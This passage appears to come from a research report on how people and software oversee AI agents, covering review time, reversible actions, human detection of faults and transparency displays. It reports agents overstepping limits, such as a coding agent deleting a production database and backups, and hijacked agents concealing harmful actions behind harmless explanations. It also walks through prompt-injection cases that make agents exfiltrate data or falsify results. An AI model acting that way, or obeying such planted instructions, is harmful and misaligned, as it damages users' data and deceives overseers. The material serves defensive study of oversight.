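A warning 3.7 calls ahead would give the reviewer enough time only if each call took the agent at least 24 seconds. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tested another forecasting monitor on simulated self-driving cars. It gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning without false alarms and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter settings, both far less than the 90 seconds the reviewer needs. Software has to respond to warnings this short. In a separate test with household agents, the monitor responded by giving the agent new instructions, which reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept about 80% of the original task completion.

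In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and backups too quickly for any reviewer to respond. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how the agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the deletion took a single request to the company's cloud provider, so no earlier harmful step could have triggered an alert.

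A company can instead make the agent wait for approval. The reviewer then always has enough time, but the work slows down. If the agent waited before each call in a 20-call task, 40 seconds of work would need half an hour of review.

### Reversible actions, spending limits and short-lived tokens

An overseer has much more time to catch a mistake that can be undone. If the sales agent deletes a file and the company keeps deleted files for 30 days, the overseer has up to 30 days to notice, provided nobody needs the file sooner. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that the share of reversible actions in a task follows from the agent's tools, so a company can work it out before the agent starts. Changes to the agent's context, the text it is working from, are always reversible because software can cut the text back, but the agent's effects on the outside world are only partly reversible.

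Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. They put 62.1% in the lowest class, for tools that only read, and 21.5% in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and most of the others moved to a higher class.

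They set three conditions for fully undoing an action. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent concerned must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Saving the customer list in a private folder can meet all three. Emailing it to a stranger fails the third, even if there is a backup. The PocketOS case shows that backups also need protection from the agent. Restoring even a good backup can cause damage if it wipes out work that a colleague has done since.

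Review takes much less time if agents wait for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs through a program that applied such a rule. It would have paused for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At 90 seconds per approval, that is around two and a half minutes of review per run. The program would also have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused 18. The program would have paused the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The replay did not test whether a reviewer would have refused the harmful actions.

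*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that only 27 offered any way to reverse what an agent had done. Even fewer offered a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

A spending limit caps the loss during a review, though it doesn't give the reviewer more time. An agent that spends $20 on advertising every two seconds would spend $900 during a 90-second review. With a total limit of $200, it would stop after ten purchases. The limit has to cover the total, because a $200 limit on each purchase would allow all 45. A company could also limit how many customer records an agent may export in an hour. Such limits are little help when a single action does the harm, as with the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

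Short-lived tokens limit how long an agent can continue. The delegated token in the earlier example expires at 2:05 a.m., less than five minutes after the export, which leaves time for more than 140 calls. A one-minute token would allow about 30 calls and would expire before the reviewer had finished. But it helps only if the agent can't renew it automatically, and it would still leave time to email the list, which takes two seconds.

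## How well people notice what their agents do wrong

Approval prompts, spending limits and short-lived tokens give an overseer time to step in, but that time only helps if the overseer notices what the agent did wrong. In three recent experiments, people missed 46%, 61% and about 91% of the faults researchers put in front of them. Studies of older kinds of automation gave good reason to expect this.

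### The out-of-the-loop problem

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise the main one: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this in 1995. People made navigation decisions for a car trip with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. At the lowest of five levels of automation, people decided alone. At the other four, the program suggested a choice, acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or decided by itself. When the program then failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide without it.

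People who had left the decisions to the program could report the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they had worse comprehension of what those facts meant for the trip. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which someone who watches a program decide does less of the thinking that the decision requires.

For *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had thirty people run a simulated control task with different parts automated. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people also recovered worse when it failed. Their situation awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, perhaps because they had more attention left for the situation.

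In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced people's awareness and made them perform worse after a failure. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as AI agents already do.

AI agents' failures are also harder to notice than the expert system's. When the expert system stopped working, people knew they had to take over. An agent that has misunderstood its task usually keeps going and produces something that looks finished.

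### Nine compromised agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice that an attacker has turned their agent against them. They built HAT-Lab, a set of nine simulated tasks, and had 303 people recruited online do three each.

In one task, an email instructed the agent to collect personal details from the inbox, send them to the attacker and delete both messages. In another, a taxi service's description told the agent to add $10 to a competitor's fare. In a third, hidden text in a depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed. Participants knew only that they had a job to finish. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

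Among participants who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% suspected something. The paper's other headline figure, 2.7%, counts only those who could also describe the attack correctly, about a third of those who suspected something.

Li and colleagues describe 8.6% as the share of participants who noticed an attack, but it is probably the share of tasks in which someone noticed one. If the noticing rates under the three kinds of warning were shares of people, about 43 participants would have noticed something, but Li and colleagues report 85 elsewhere. If the rates are shares of tasks, any one attack had about a 91% chance of going unnoticed, and 28% of the participants became suspicious at least once in their three tasks.

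Stronger warnings helped. A reminder beside every answer raised the rate to 20%. An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25% and raised the rate of correct descriptions from 2.7% to 17.2%. The exact gain is uncertain because the paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

Even in the best of these results, people missed three quarters of the attacks despite an alert at the right moment. The researchers could time the alerts this well because they knew where the attacks were. Real warning software would also interrupt harmless work, and people would soon learn to click past it.

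The alert worked best where checking was easy. For a cover letter with an odd spelling, the share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40%. For the emails, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%, because participants would have had to work out what the agent had sent and deleted. Some people who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system and trusted it more. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

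Technical expertise didn't help. With the disclaimer alone, IT professionals noticed 6.8% of the attacks and other participants noticed 9.6%. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the IT professionals noticed, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues suggest that experts check the quality of an agent's output but don't question how the agent produced it. That is plausible, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

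Participants who trusted the agent's output during a task noticed 7% of the attacks, compared with 23% for those who didn't. The lower trust may be a result of noticing attacks rather than a cause, since anyone who spots something odd will trust the output less. In the same analysis, neither trust measured before the experiment nor people's confidence in their ability to spot problems made a difference.

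### Code that passes its tests

Agents can make mistakes without being attacked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, which made the supplied tests fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the supplied tests. Participants had been told that these tests covered only basic functions.

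Participants readily found the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they have checked), behavioural oversight (what they do to check) and effective oversight (whether they find and fix the defect). Participants went beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but their extra checks often couldn't have exposed the defect.

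In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. The table shows where the 43 failures occurred and the closest matching level in Endsley's model.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Closest level |
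|---|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 | Perception |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 | Perception |
| Tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there | 5 | Perception |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | Comprehension |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | None, since awareness was sufficient |

By this count, 34 of the 43 failures were at the perception level. But a person has to understand the billing rules to think of testing a refund, so some of the 34 may have begun with poor comprehension. The anaesthesia researchers had the same difficulty separating the two levels.

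The participants also wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their pulse and breathing. Neither gave a reliable sign of effective oversight. Overall, participants' eyes settled on new points less often in the tasks where they fixed the defect. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other did so more often in the task where they fixed it.

Time spent was a better sign of whether participants dealt with a silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they did and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, and they spent a larger share of the longer sessions not typing. Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing the defect, so a company couldn't expect the same benefit just from making its reviewers work more slowly.

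People's own ratings were of limited use. Their confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Their thoroughness ratings did differ, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The thoroughness ratings were informative mainly when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's two tasks, because different people may use the scale differently.

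A visible failure seems to have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

Programming skill helped here, unlike in HAT-Lab. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The two studies may not conflict, because knowing how to program helps a person test a billing function but helps less in recognising that an attacker has altered the agent's reference material.

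### Reviewing an agent's answers

Agents that browse the web usually keep a record of their steps that a user can in principle read, though this can take a long time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, which is probably longer than looking up the answer.

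People who check only an agent's answer can miss a faulty method. At a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average those results. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the test marked it correct. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

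*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such reviews, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the participants in those attempts noticed the estimate, and none of them arrived at the right figure.

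In the second experiment, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Part of this gap may come from the tasks, which differed between the summaries. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, much as an analyst might accept the 2 a.m. export because preparing for a meeting is reasonable.

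The third experiment compared the ordinary record of steps with a new display built around the requirements and assumptions. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
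| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting two more correct answers with the new display. The new display also made them more confident when they missed an error. A study of twelve people can't rule out a modest benefit.

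The added confidence may have come from the display, which put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere.

### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise an agent while it works. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, which is a web design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Each of the 22 participants used eight of the sites alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator using the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

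On average across the 16 patterns, participants avoided the trap 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14 patterns, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Supervision helped most with the ticked box, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Avoidance fell from 40% to 25% on a site that falsely implied visitors had to register.

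Operator itself may account for much of the improvement. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the sixteen patterns and stopped to ask the user at the other five. Participants who supervised it did worst on those five. It is good for an agent to pause before a doubtful step, but the pause helps only if the person then makes a better decision.

Participants also noticed less while supervising. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of the supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone. They followed the agent's path down the page and ignored everything else on it. One said of the products the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took attention away from the website. Participants often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped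 the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests.

Mitchell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to each one. Waghmare and Sufi's replay paused agents only before actions that were hard to undo, but it still averaged about 1.6 pauses per run. At that rate, an employee who started 40 runs a day would get about 64 prompts.

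However, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user should approve 99% of all requests. To measure fatigue, a company would need to know what share of harmful requests people refuse and whether that share falls as the day goes on, and the 93% figure doesn't show either.

Even a well-rested employee could approve something they shouldn't if the prompt leaves out important information. For example, a prompt to approve the sales agent's export of the customer list might omit that the idea came from a stranger's email.

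### Which level of awareness fails

The silent defects are the only failures in these studies that fit Endsley's levels reasonably well. Supervisors who never looked at the rest of a web page made the perception error that Endsley's taxonomy calls "failure to monitor". People who accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable had the agent's steps in front of them, which suggests a comprehension error. But some of them may have overlooked the step that went wrong.

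HAT-Lab's results can't be sorted this way. Li and colleagues use "perceive" to mean having a suspicion, which is closer to comprehension in Endsley's sense. The study recorded the same answer whether a participant who wasn't suspicious of the inflated taxi fare hadn't read it, had read it and thought it normal, or had no way of knowing the real fare.

None of the four experiments scored projection. Nobody asked the participants to predict what the agent would do next or what its last step would lead to. Supervisors who stopped Operator when it surprised them must still have had some expectation of what it would do.

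The reports of the four experiments don't mention using SAGAT or an equivalent test, whereas Endsley and Kaber used SAGAT in their 1999 study. SAGAT would suit studies of agent oversight well. A researcher could freeze the email task just after the agent replies to the attacker, hide the screen and ask which messages the agent has read, whether the reply serves the user's request, and what the agent will do next. The researcher could check answers to the first question against the agent's log, and answers to the third as well if the attack is scripted. In the four experiments, a participant who accepted a bad result might have answered any of these three questions wrongly if asked.

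### Monitoring as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task. An overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. This works only if the cues are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly.

The overlap with Endsley's model is large. Available cues and their detection correspond to perception. Interpretation covers comprehension and some projection, since it includes judging how likely and serious the harm is. Gaube and colleagues mention situation awareness separately, alongside authority, skill and willingness, as something an overseer needs in order to intervene.

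Signal detection theory also accounts for false alarms, which Endsley's three levels leave out. It separates how well people tell bad cases from good ones from how readily they raise the alarm. The usual measure of the former is

d′ = z(share of bad cases caught) − z(share of good cases flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A person who can't tell the two kinds of case apart scores 0, however many alarms they raise.

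The Meta study of stolen advertising accounts shows why the separation is useful. Human reviewers caught 26 of 50 takeovers and wrongly flagged 25 of 347 legitimate accounts, a d′ of about 1.5. The AI agent caught 46 takeovers and wrongly flagged 138 legitimate accounts, a d′ of about 1.7. The agent was therefore only slightly better at telling stolen accounts from legitimate ones, and it caught far more takeovers mainly because it flagged accounts more readily.

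Every HAT-Lab task contained an attack, so the results don't show how often participants would have been suspicious of an honest agent. The stronger warnings may have made people better at recognising attacks, or just more willing to answer "unsure". The rise in correct descriptions suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

How readily an overseer should step in depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. If p is the probability that the agent's action is harmful, stopping it is worthwhile when

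p × (cost of missing a harmful action) > (1 − p) × (cost of stopping a harmless one)

If an unnecessary stop costs $10 and a leaked customer list costs $10,000, the employee should stop the export whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.1%. Each stop would be the right decision, even though nearly all of them would be unnecessary. But an employee whose manager counts finished tasks loses credit for every stop and perhaps none for a leak, and will be much slower to intervene.

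The theory is less useful when the overseer doesn't yet know what would count as a bad result, because there is no fixed signal to detect. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the agent's first answer. One accepted five recipes out of six as "probably good enough".

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge's irony and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires critical thinking, vigilance and knowledge of the work. People keep these abilities by looking for evidence, comparing possibilities and correcting their own mistakes. Agents take over much of this, so the people who must catch their errors get less practice at recognising them. Newcomers may never learn the work well enough to oversee it.

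They add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent would be harder to oversee, even if no developer intended it.

They first answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is still unfolding, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The silent-defect experiment gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. People can evidently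 improve within one session when they see their results, but in ordinary work nobody may ever tell them what they missed.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can create unjustified trust and that no display relieves a reviewer's fatigue. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third experiment, the clearer display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which supports the point about trust.

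Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, as some people expect. They add that training agents on human preferences relies on the same human judgement that they believe is getting worse. According to Passi and Singh, very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people relax and rare failures are harder to notice. A company might still prefer the reliable agent if it makes so few mistakes that it does less harm in total, even when people miss most of them.

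There is little evidence that overseeing agents itself erodes people's concentration or skill. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, or from developers' own accounts of losing concentration. The four experiments on overseeing agents were each too short to detect a gradual loss of skill.

The claim about skill is more convincing than the claim about fatigue, because it assumes only that skilled people oversee better and that people become skilled by doing the work. In the silent-defect results, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, which supports the first assumption, at least for programming. If those beginners leave all their programming to agents, they may never become as skilled as the advanced programmers.

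## Displays and software that support the overseer

Some of the people who missed their agents' faults didn't have the information that would have revealed those faults, and a better display might have helped. The US Army Research Laboratory has worked on such displays for more than a decade, at first for soldiers who supervise robots, and started from Endsley's three levels.

### What an operator needs to see

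*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides what an operator needs to see about an agent into three parts, one for each of Endsley's levels. Its examples use a robot that carries a squad's supplies.

| Part of the display | What it answers | Level it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and goals | What is the agent doing, and what is it trying to achieve? | Perception | The robot is heading for the rally point by the east road |
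| Reasoning | Why is it doing this, and within what limits? | Comprehension | The west road is shorter but would drain the battery |
| Predicted outcomes | What will happen, and how certain is that? | Projection | It should arrive in 10 to 15 minutes with a third of its battery left |

In Endsley's model, comprehension and projection build on what a person has perceived, but the parts of the display don't build on each other this way. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

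They also warn that transparency shouldn't always increase trust. If the display shows that the robot's map is out of date, the operator should trust the robot's route less. A good display therefore leads operators to accept more of the agent's sound proposals and reject more of its bad ones. Researchers have to count the two separately, as in signal detection theory.

A later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), extended the model to include information that the person gives the agent. For example, an agent's display might list three constraints behind its plan, and the operator might know from an intelligence report that one no longer matters. The operator can then tell the agent to drop it. Without the display, the operator might never have learned that the agent was still using that constraint.

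### Experiments with transparent agents

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the three parts with people who used a computer to send unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a first plan and a second. Participants did eight missions with a display of the basic plan, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with a display that also showed its predictions and their uncertainty.

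In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the agent's advice wrong. Anyone who always followed it would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research for military operations, quotes the gains from each addition.

| Added to the display | Accepting the agent's advice when it was right | Rejecting it when it was wrong |
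|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Up 11% | Up 12% |
| Predictions and uncertainty | Up 2% | Up a further 14% |

The predictions helped participants mainly to catch bad plans, which is what an overseer most needs to do. Participants' workload and response times didn't increase. In a replication that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, people again did best with the fullest display but took longer to respond.

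Another experiment in the same review measured awareness directly, with SAGAT-style questions. Participants followed a supply robot on a screen while they watched for threats. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its actions better when the display included its predictions as well as its reasoning. The difference was modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Perception scores were the same with every display, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain.

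More detail can also do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied people who guided a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader. When the agent recommended a new route, one group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as "1 hour". Seeing the reason made people less likely to follow bad advice uncritically, but those who also saw the age were about as complacent as those who saw no reason. The age was relevant, since an hour-old fog report may well be out of date, but it was hard to interpret.

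In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes and could compare the two themselves. The agent's reasons did not help participants overall, and seemed to hurt those who had scored high on a questionnaire about complacency.

### Mixed results across studies

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, eight of which used the army model. Nine measured situation awareness. Some found that it improved and others found no effect. Only two studies found a higher workload, and one of those attributed it to the extra text people had to read. Performance was better in most of the comparisons but not all of them.

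The most important exception for AI agents comes from a nuclear control room simulator, where licensed operators supervised an automated agent that ran the start-up of a whole plant. One arrangement gave them separate displays of the agent's current and past actions. In the other, they had to work out the state of the plant from its own readings. With the agent's displays, the operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked information less often. They did no better at handling upsets, and their workload was the same. They may have been watching the agent's displays instead of the plant's readings.

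In the same series of experiments, transparency worked well when the automation controlled single components. The display showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled, so operators could see the activity and its effects together. They responded faster and found the work easier.

Of the 17 experiments, 12 used students or other people without experience of the work, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. More recent evidence is still favourable on the whole. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found that transparency affected awareness and performance, but not workload, in a test with ships that avoid collisions automatically. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, who found a large gain in accuracy and a medium one in speed. They also found that transparency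 made people depend more on the automation, which is an advantage as long as the automation is right.

The results differ most on whether showing uncertainty helps. It helped in the vehicle missions and made no difference with the supply robot. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people used a decision aid more accurately when they could see how it worked, but not when they could see its confidence level. The way displays express uncertainty may explain some of these differences. For example, a rise in reliability from 95% to 99% cuts errors from one in 20 to one in 100, but it seems slight when given as percentages.

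The armed forces that paid for much of this research are now buying AI agents, but their testing methods are not yet adequate for them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions that agents undermine, including that a person can supervise the system. It does not assess that assumption because doing so requires experiments with people, which were outside its scope.

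### Awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork

A display about the agent covers only part of what an overseer needs to know. In a 2023 article, Endsley divided awareness in a team of people and AI into three kinds, which Hildebrandt (2026) summarises in *Governing the Transition to Action*. Taskwork awareness concerns the job itself, which for the 2 a.m. export includes what the customer list contains and whether a sales meeting is coming up. Agent awareness concerns the AI system's behaviour and reliability, such as whether it tends to collect more data than it needs. Teamwork awareness concerns how people and agents coordinate, including who has to approve an export when the employee is asleep.

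An overseer can have one kind of knowledge without the others. An analyst may understand why the agent exported the list but not know that the employee expects the analyst to stop such exports.

Endsley also distinguishes transparency, which is available while the system works, from explainability, which helps people understand afterwards why it did what it did. The National Academies committee made the same distinction. It expected people under time pressure to rely on the live display, and explanations mostly to improve their mental models for later use. Because AI systems can change as they learn, those mental models go out of date, which makes the live display more important.

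The committee also reports an opposing view that people in demanding situations are too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works, so they would need to learn about it beforehand, in training and planning, or afterwards, in a review. For an agent that makes a call every two seconds, this seems right about most calls, since nobody can read a new set of reasons that often. A live display is still practical where the agent has to stop and wait for approval.

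*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a compromise in which a system displays reasons and predictions during planning or when much is uncertain, and only brief cues while it carries out the plan. This is a design proposal, illustrated with scenarios.

In 2020, Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, robotics researchers at MIT, applied Endsley's levels to explanations of AI systems. In their framework, an explanation for perception covers what a system did, one for comprehension why it did it, and one for projection what it would do next or in other circumstances. They also proposed testing explanations with SAGAT-style questions. A company could use these questions to check whether its employees learned anything from an agent's explanation, instead of asking whether they liked it.

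### A display for the 2 a.m. export

Suppose the employee asked the sales agent to sort the inbox and draft replies, and one of the emails contained a prompt injection. The agent has just exported the customer list but hasn't sent it anywhere yet. A display based on the army model might look like this, with the agent's own words in quotation marks.

| Part | Entry at 02:00:15 | Where it comes from |
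|---|---|---|
| State and goals | Request: sort the inbox and draft replies | Independent: the company's record of the request |
| State and goals | Latest calls: read inbox, export customer list | Independent: the gateway's log |
| State and goals | Current goal: "Finish the replies to customers" | The agent |
| Reasoning | "I need the customer list to address the replies correctly" | The agent |
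| Reasoning | Read just before the export: an email telling AI assistants to export the list | Independent: the mail server |
| Predicted outcomes | "Next I will save the drafts. No data will leave the company" | The agent |
| Predicted outcomes | Still possible: email anyone, save files or delete files, until the token expires at 02:05 | Independent: the agent's permissions and token |
| Predicted outcomes | Exports in earlier inbox tasks: none in 400 | Independent: the gateway's history |

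The agent's three entries look consistent and harmless, but the independent entries show that the request had nothing to do with customer data, that the demand for the export came in an email, and that the agent can still send the file to anyone.

A display that left out the last column would mix the two kinds of entry, and the overseer might take the agent's prediction that no data will leave the company for a fact. This hardly mattered in the experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, but it matters when an agent has been hijacked, because its stated reasoning may be part of the attack. The agents in the experiments could be mistaken or lack information, but the displays never gave false goals or invented reasons. When Mercado's agent recommended a bad plan, its stated reasoning accurately showed how it had gone wrong, and participants could compare that reasoning with what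 they knew.

The problem gets worse at the higher levels. Outside systems can record nearly everything about an agent's state, but not why it chose a step. The display can only offer a substitute, such as the material the agent read just before. Predictions have a similar gap, because an agent's past runs are a poor guide to what an attacker wants. Most of the gains in the experiments came from the agent's reasoning and predictions, so an overseer who discards everything the agent says about itself loses much of that benefit.

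A reassuring account still has some value as evidence. Suppose that, after seeing the email, the overseer puts the chance of a hijacking at 10%. Agents that haven't been hijacked always give a harmless explanation, and half of hijacked agents do. This is roughly how often one of the models in the prompt injection competition concealed a harmful action. After a harmless explanation, the chance of a hijacking is

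(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5%

The explanation lowers the chance that the agent has been hijacked from 10% to 5%. With the costs assumed earlier, stopping the export is worthwhile once that chance reaches 0.1%, so the overseer should still block the file. If the attacker's email also dictates a good explanation, so that every hijacked agent gives one, the chance stays at 10%.

An account that incriminates the agent is much more useful than one that clears it. If the agent's entry reads "Exporting the list because an email asked for it", the overseer has no reason to doubt it. The agent's own words are also the best evidence when the agent has misjudged its task, since there is no suspicious email to find. The overseer can see what went wrong from an entry such as "A full copy of the list would be a thorough first step". The sensible rule is to let the agent's account raise suspicion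 but hardly ever remove it.

The independent records need protection too. A log on the employee's laptop isn't independent if the agent runs on that laptop and can edit files there. The email is a genuine record, but an attacker wrote its contents, so a second language model that summarises it for the display could follow the same planted instructions.

### Awareness in people and software together

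A company whose agents make 100,000 calls a day can't have a person look at a display for each one, so software has to do most of the watching. Endsley's model describes what one person knows, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a program that watches another program.

In 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others proposed an alternative called distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment and arises from the way its parts interact. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that each member of such a system has a view of the situation suited to its own task, and that these views only have to be compatible, not identical. Members pass on the pieces that their neighbours can use, which is known in the theory as transactive awareness.

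In the export case, the mail server stores the planted instruction, the gateway records the order of the calls, the employee knows what they asked for, and the analyst on duty knows which exports the company allows. No single person or system needs all of this information, but the gateway's alert has to reach the analyst with the email and the request attached. An investigator following this theory would look for where information was not passed on.

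Endsley, who denies that equipment can be aware of anything, defines team awareness by what each member knows. The National Academies explain that each member must have the awareness their own responsibilities require, even if other members already have it. Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but a spam filter kept it from investigators. On Endsley's account, nobody at the police was aware of the tip. Supporters of the distributed theory would also call this a failure, because the tip never reached anyone who could use it.

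The two accounts differ more when software can act without a person. An OAuth server that refuses a used authorisation code stops a thief even if nobody knows about the attempt. Endsley's objection that a log can't stop a thief if nobody reads it therefore doesn't apply to the server, but it does apply whenever somebody has to decide what the employee wanted.

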